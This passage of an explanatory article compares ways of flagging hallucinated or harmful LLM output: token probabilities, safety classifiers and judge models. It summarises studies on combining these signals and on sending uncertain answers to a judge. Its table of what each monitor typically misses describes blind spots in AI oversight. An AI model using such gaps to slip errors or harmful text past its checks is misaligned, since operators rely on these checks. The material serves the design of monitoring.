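| | Token probabilities | Safety classifier | Judge or fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
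| Cost | Microseconds per answer once the logprobs are available | Under a millisecond per token for a small model | From a few cents to several dollars per 1,000 answers |
| Delay | Can score every token, but useful evidence may come late or only at the first wrong token | Can score every token, but has to wait for harmful content to appear | Usually waits for a complete claim or answer |
| Access | Logits or logprobs | Prompt and response (some also use internal activations) | Text, plus a source or reliable knowledge |
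| Explanation of the alarm | Shows where the model was uncertain, but not what is wrong | Shows where the text became harmful and, in some systems, which policy it broke | Can identify the false claim, though the explanation may itself be wrong |
| Typical misses | Confident falsehoods, harmful text that is normal for the model | Harm outside its policies or training examples | Errors that it shares with the model, unanswerable questions, model changes |

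### Combining the two kinds of evidence

Chauhan, Gyanchandani and Bouchard (2026), in *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?*, trained classifiers to combine several scores for the same answer, including token probabilities, agreement between ten samples, and the model's assessment of its own answer. In experiments on four Gemini and GPT models, the combination beat the best single score in 30 of 32 settings.

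The researchers also tested combinations of only some of the scores on five sets of short questions. Averaged over the four models and five sets, the AUROC was 0.73 with only the token probabilities of a single answer, 0.79 with only text-based scores, which need no probabilities, and 0.82 with all the scores. Adding probabilities to the text-based scores therefore raised the AUROC by about 0.03. Combining different probability scores improved on the best of them by less than 0.01, which suggests that they mostly contain the same information. As few as 100 labelled answers were enough for some of the gains. None of the scores used retrieved documents, so the study doesn't show how much probabilities would add to a fact-checker with good sources.

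A second model can provide some of that outside knowledge. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They passed each answer through a second model and combined a classifier on that model's hidden states with one on the original model's. This raised the average AUROC for self-consistent errors from 0.81 to 0.86 when they trained and tested on the same question set.

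The original model's internal evidence helped less as the second model improved. For answers from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, a Llama model with 70 billion scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with that evidence. When the second model was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the best combination gave the original model's evidence no weight. A weak second model may also add nothing. In *Two-Token Features and Small-Large Ensembles for VLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), adding a large judge to a small detector for image descriptions left the results essentially unchanged because the judge performed poorly.

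Operators can also use the checks in sequence to save money. If an entropy monitor sends only its most uncertain 10% of answers to GPT-6 Sol, the judge costs about $0.41 per 1,000 answers instead of $4.10. But the judge never receives the confident falsehoods that the monitor misses. If the monitor misses 20% of errors, the system can catch at most 80%, however good the judge is. Also sending the judge a random sample of the confident answers would catch a few of the missed errors and, more usefully, let the operator estimate how many there are.
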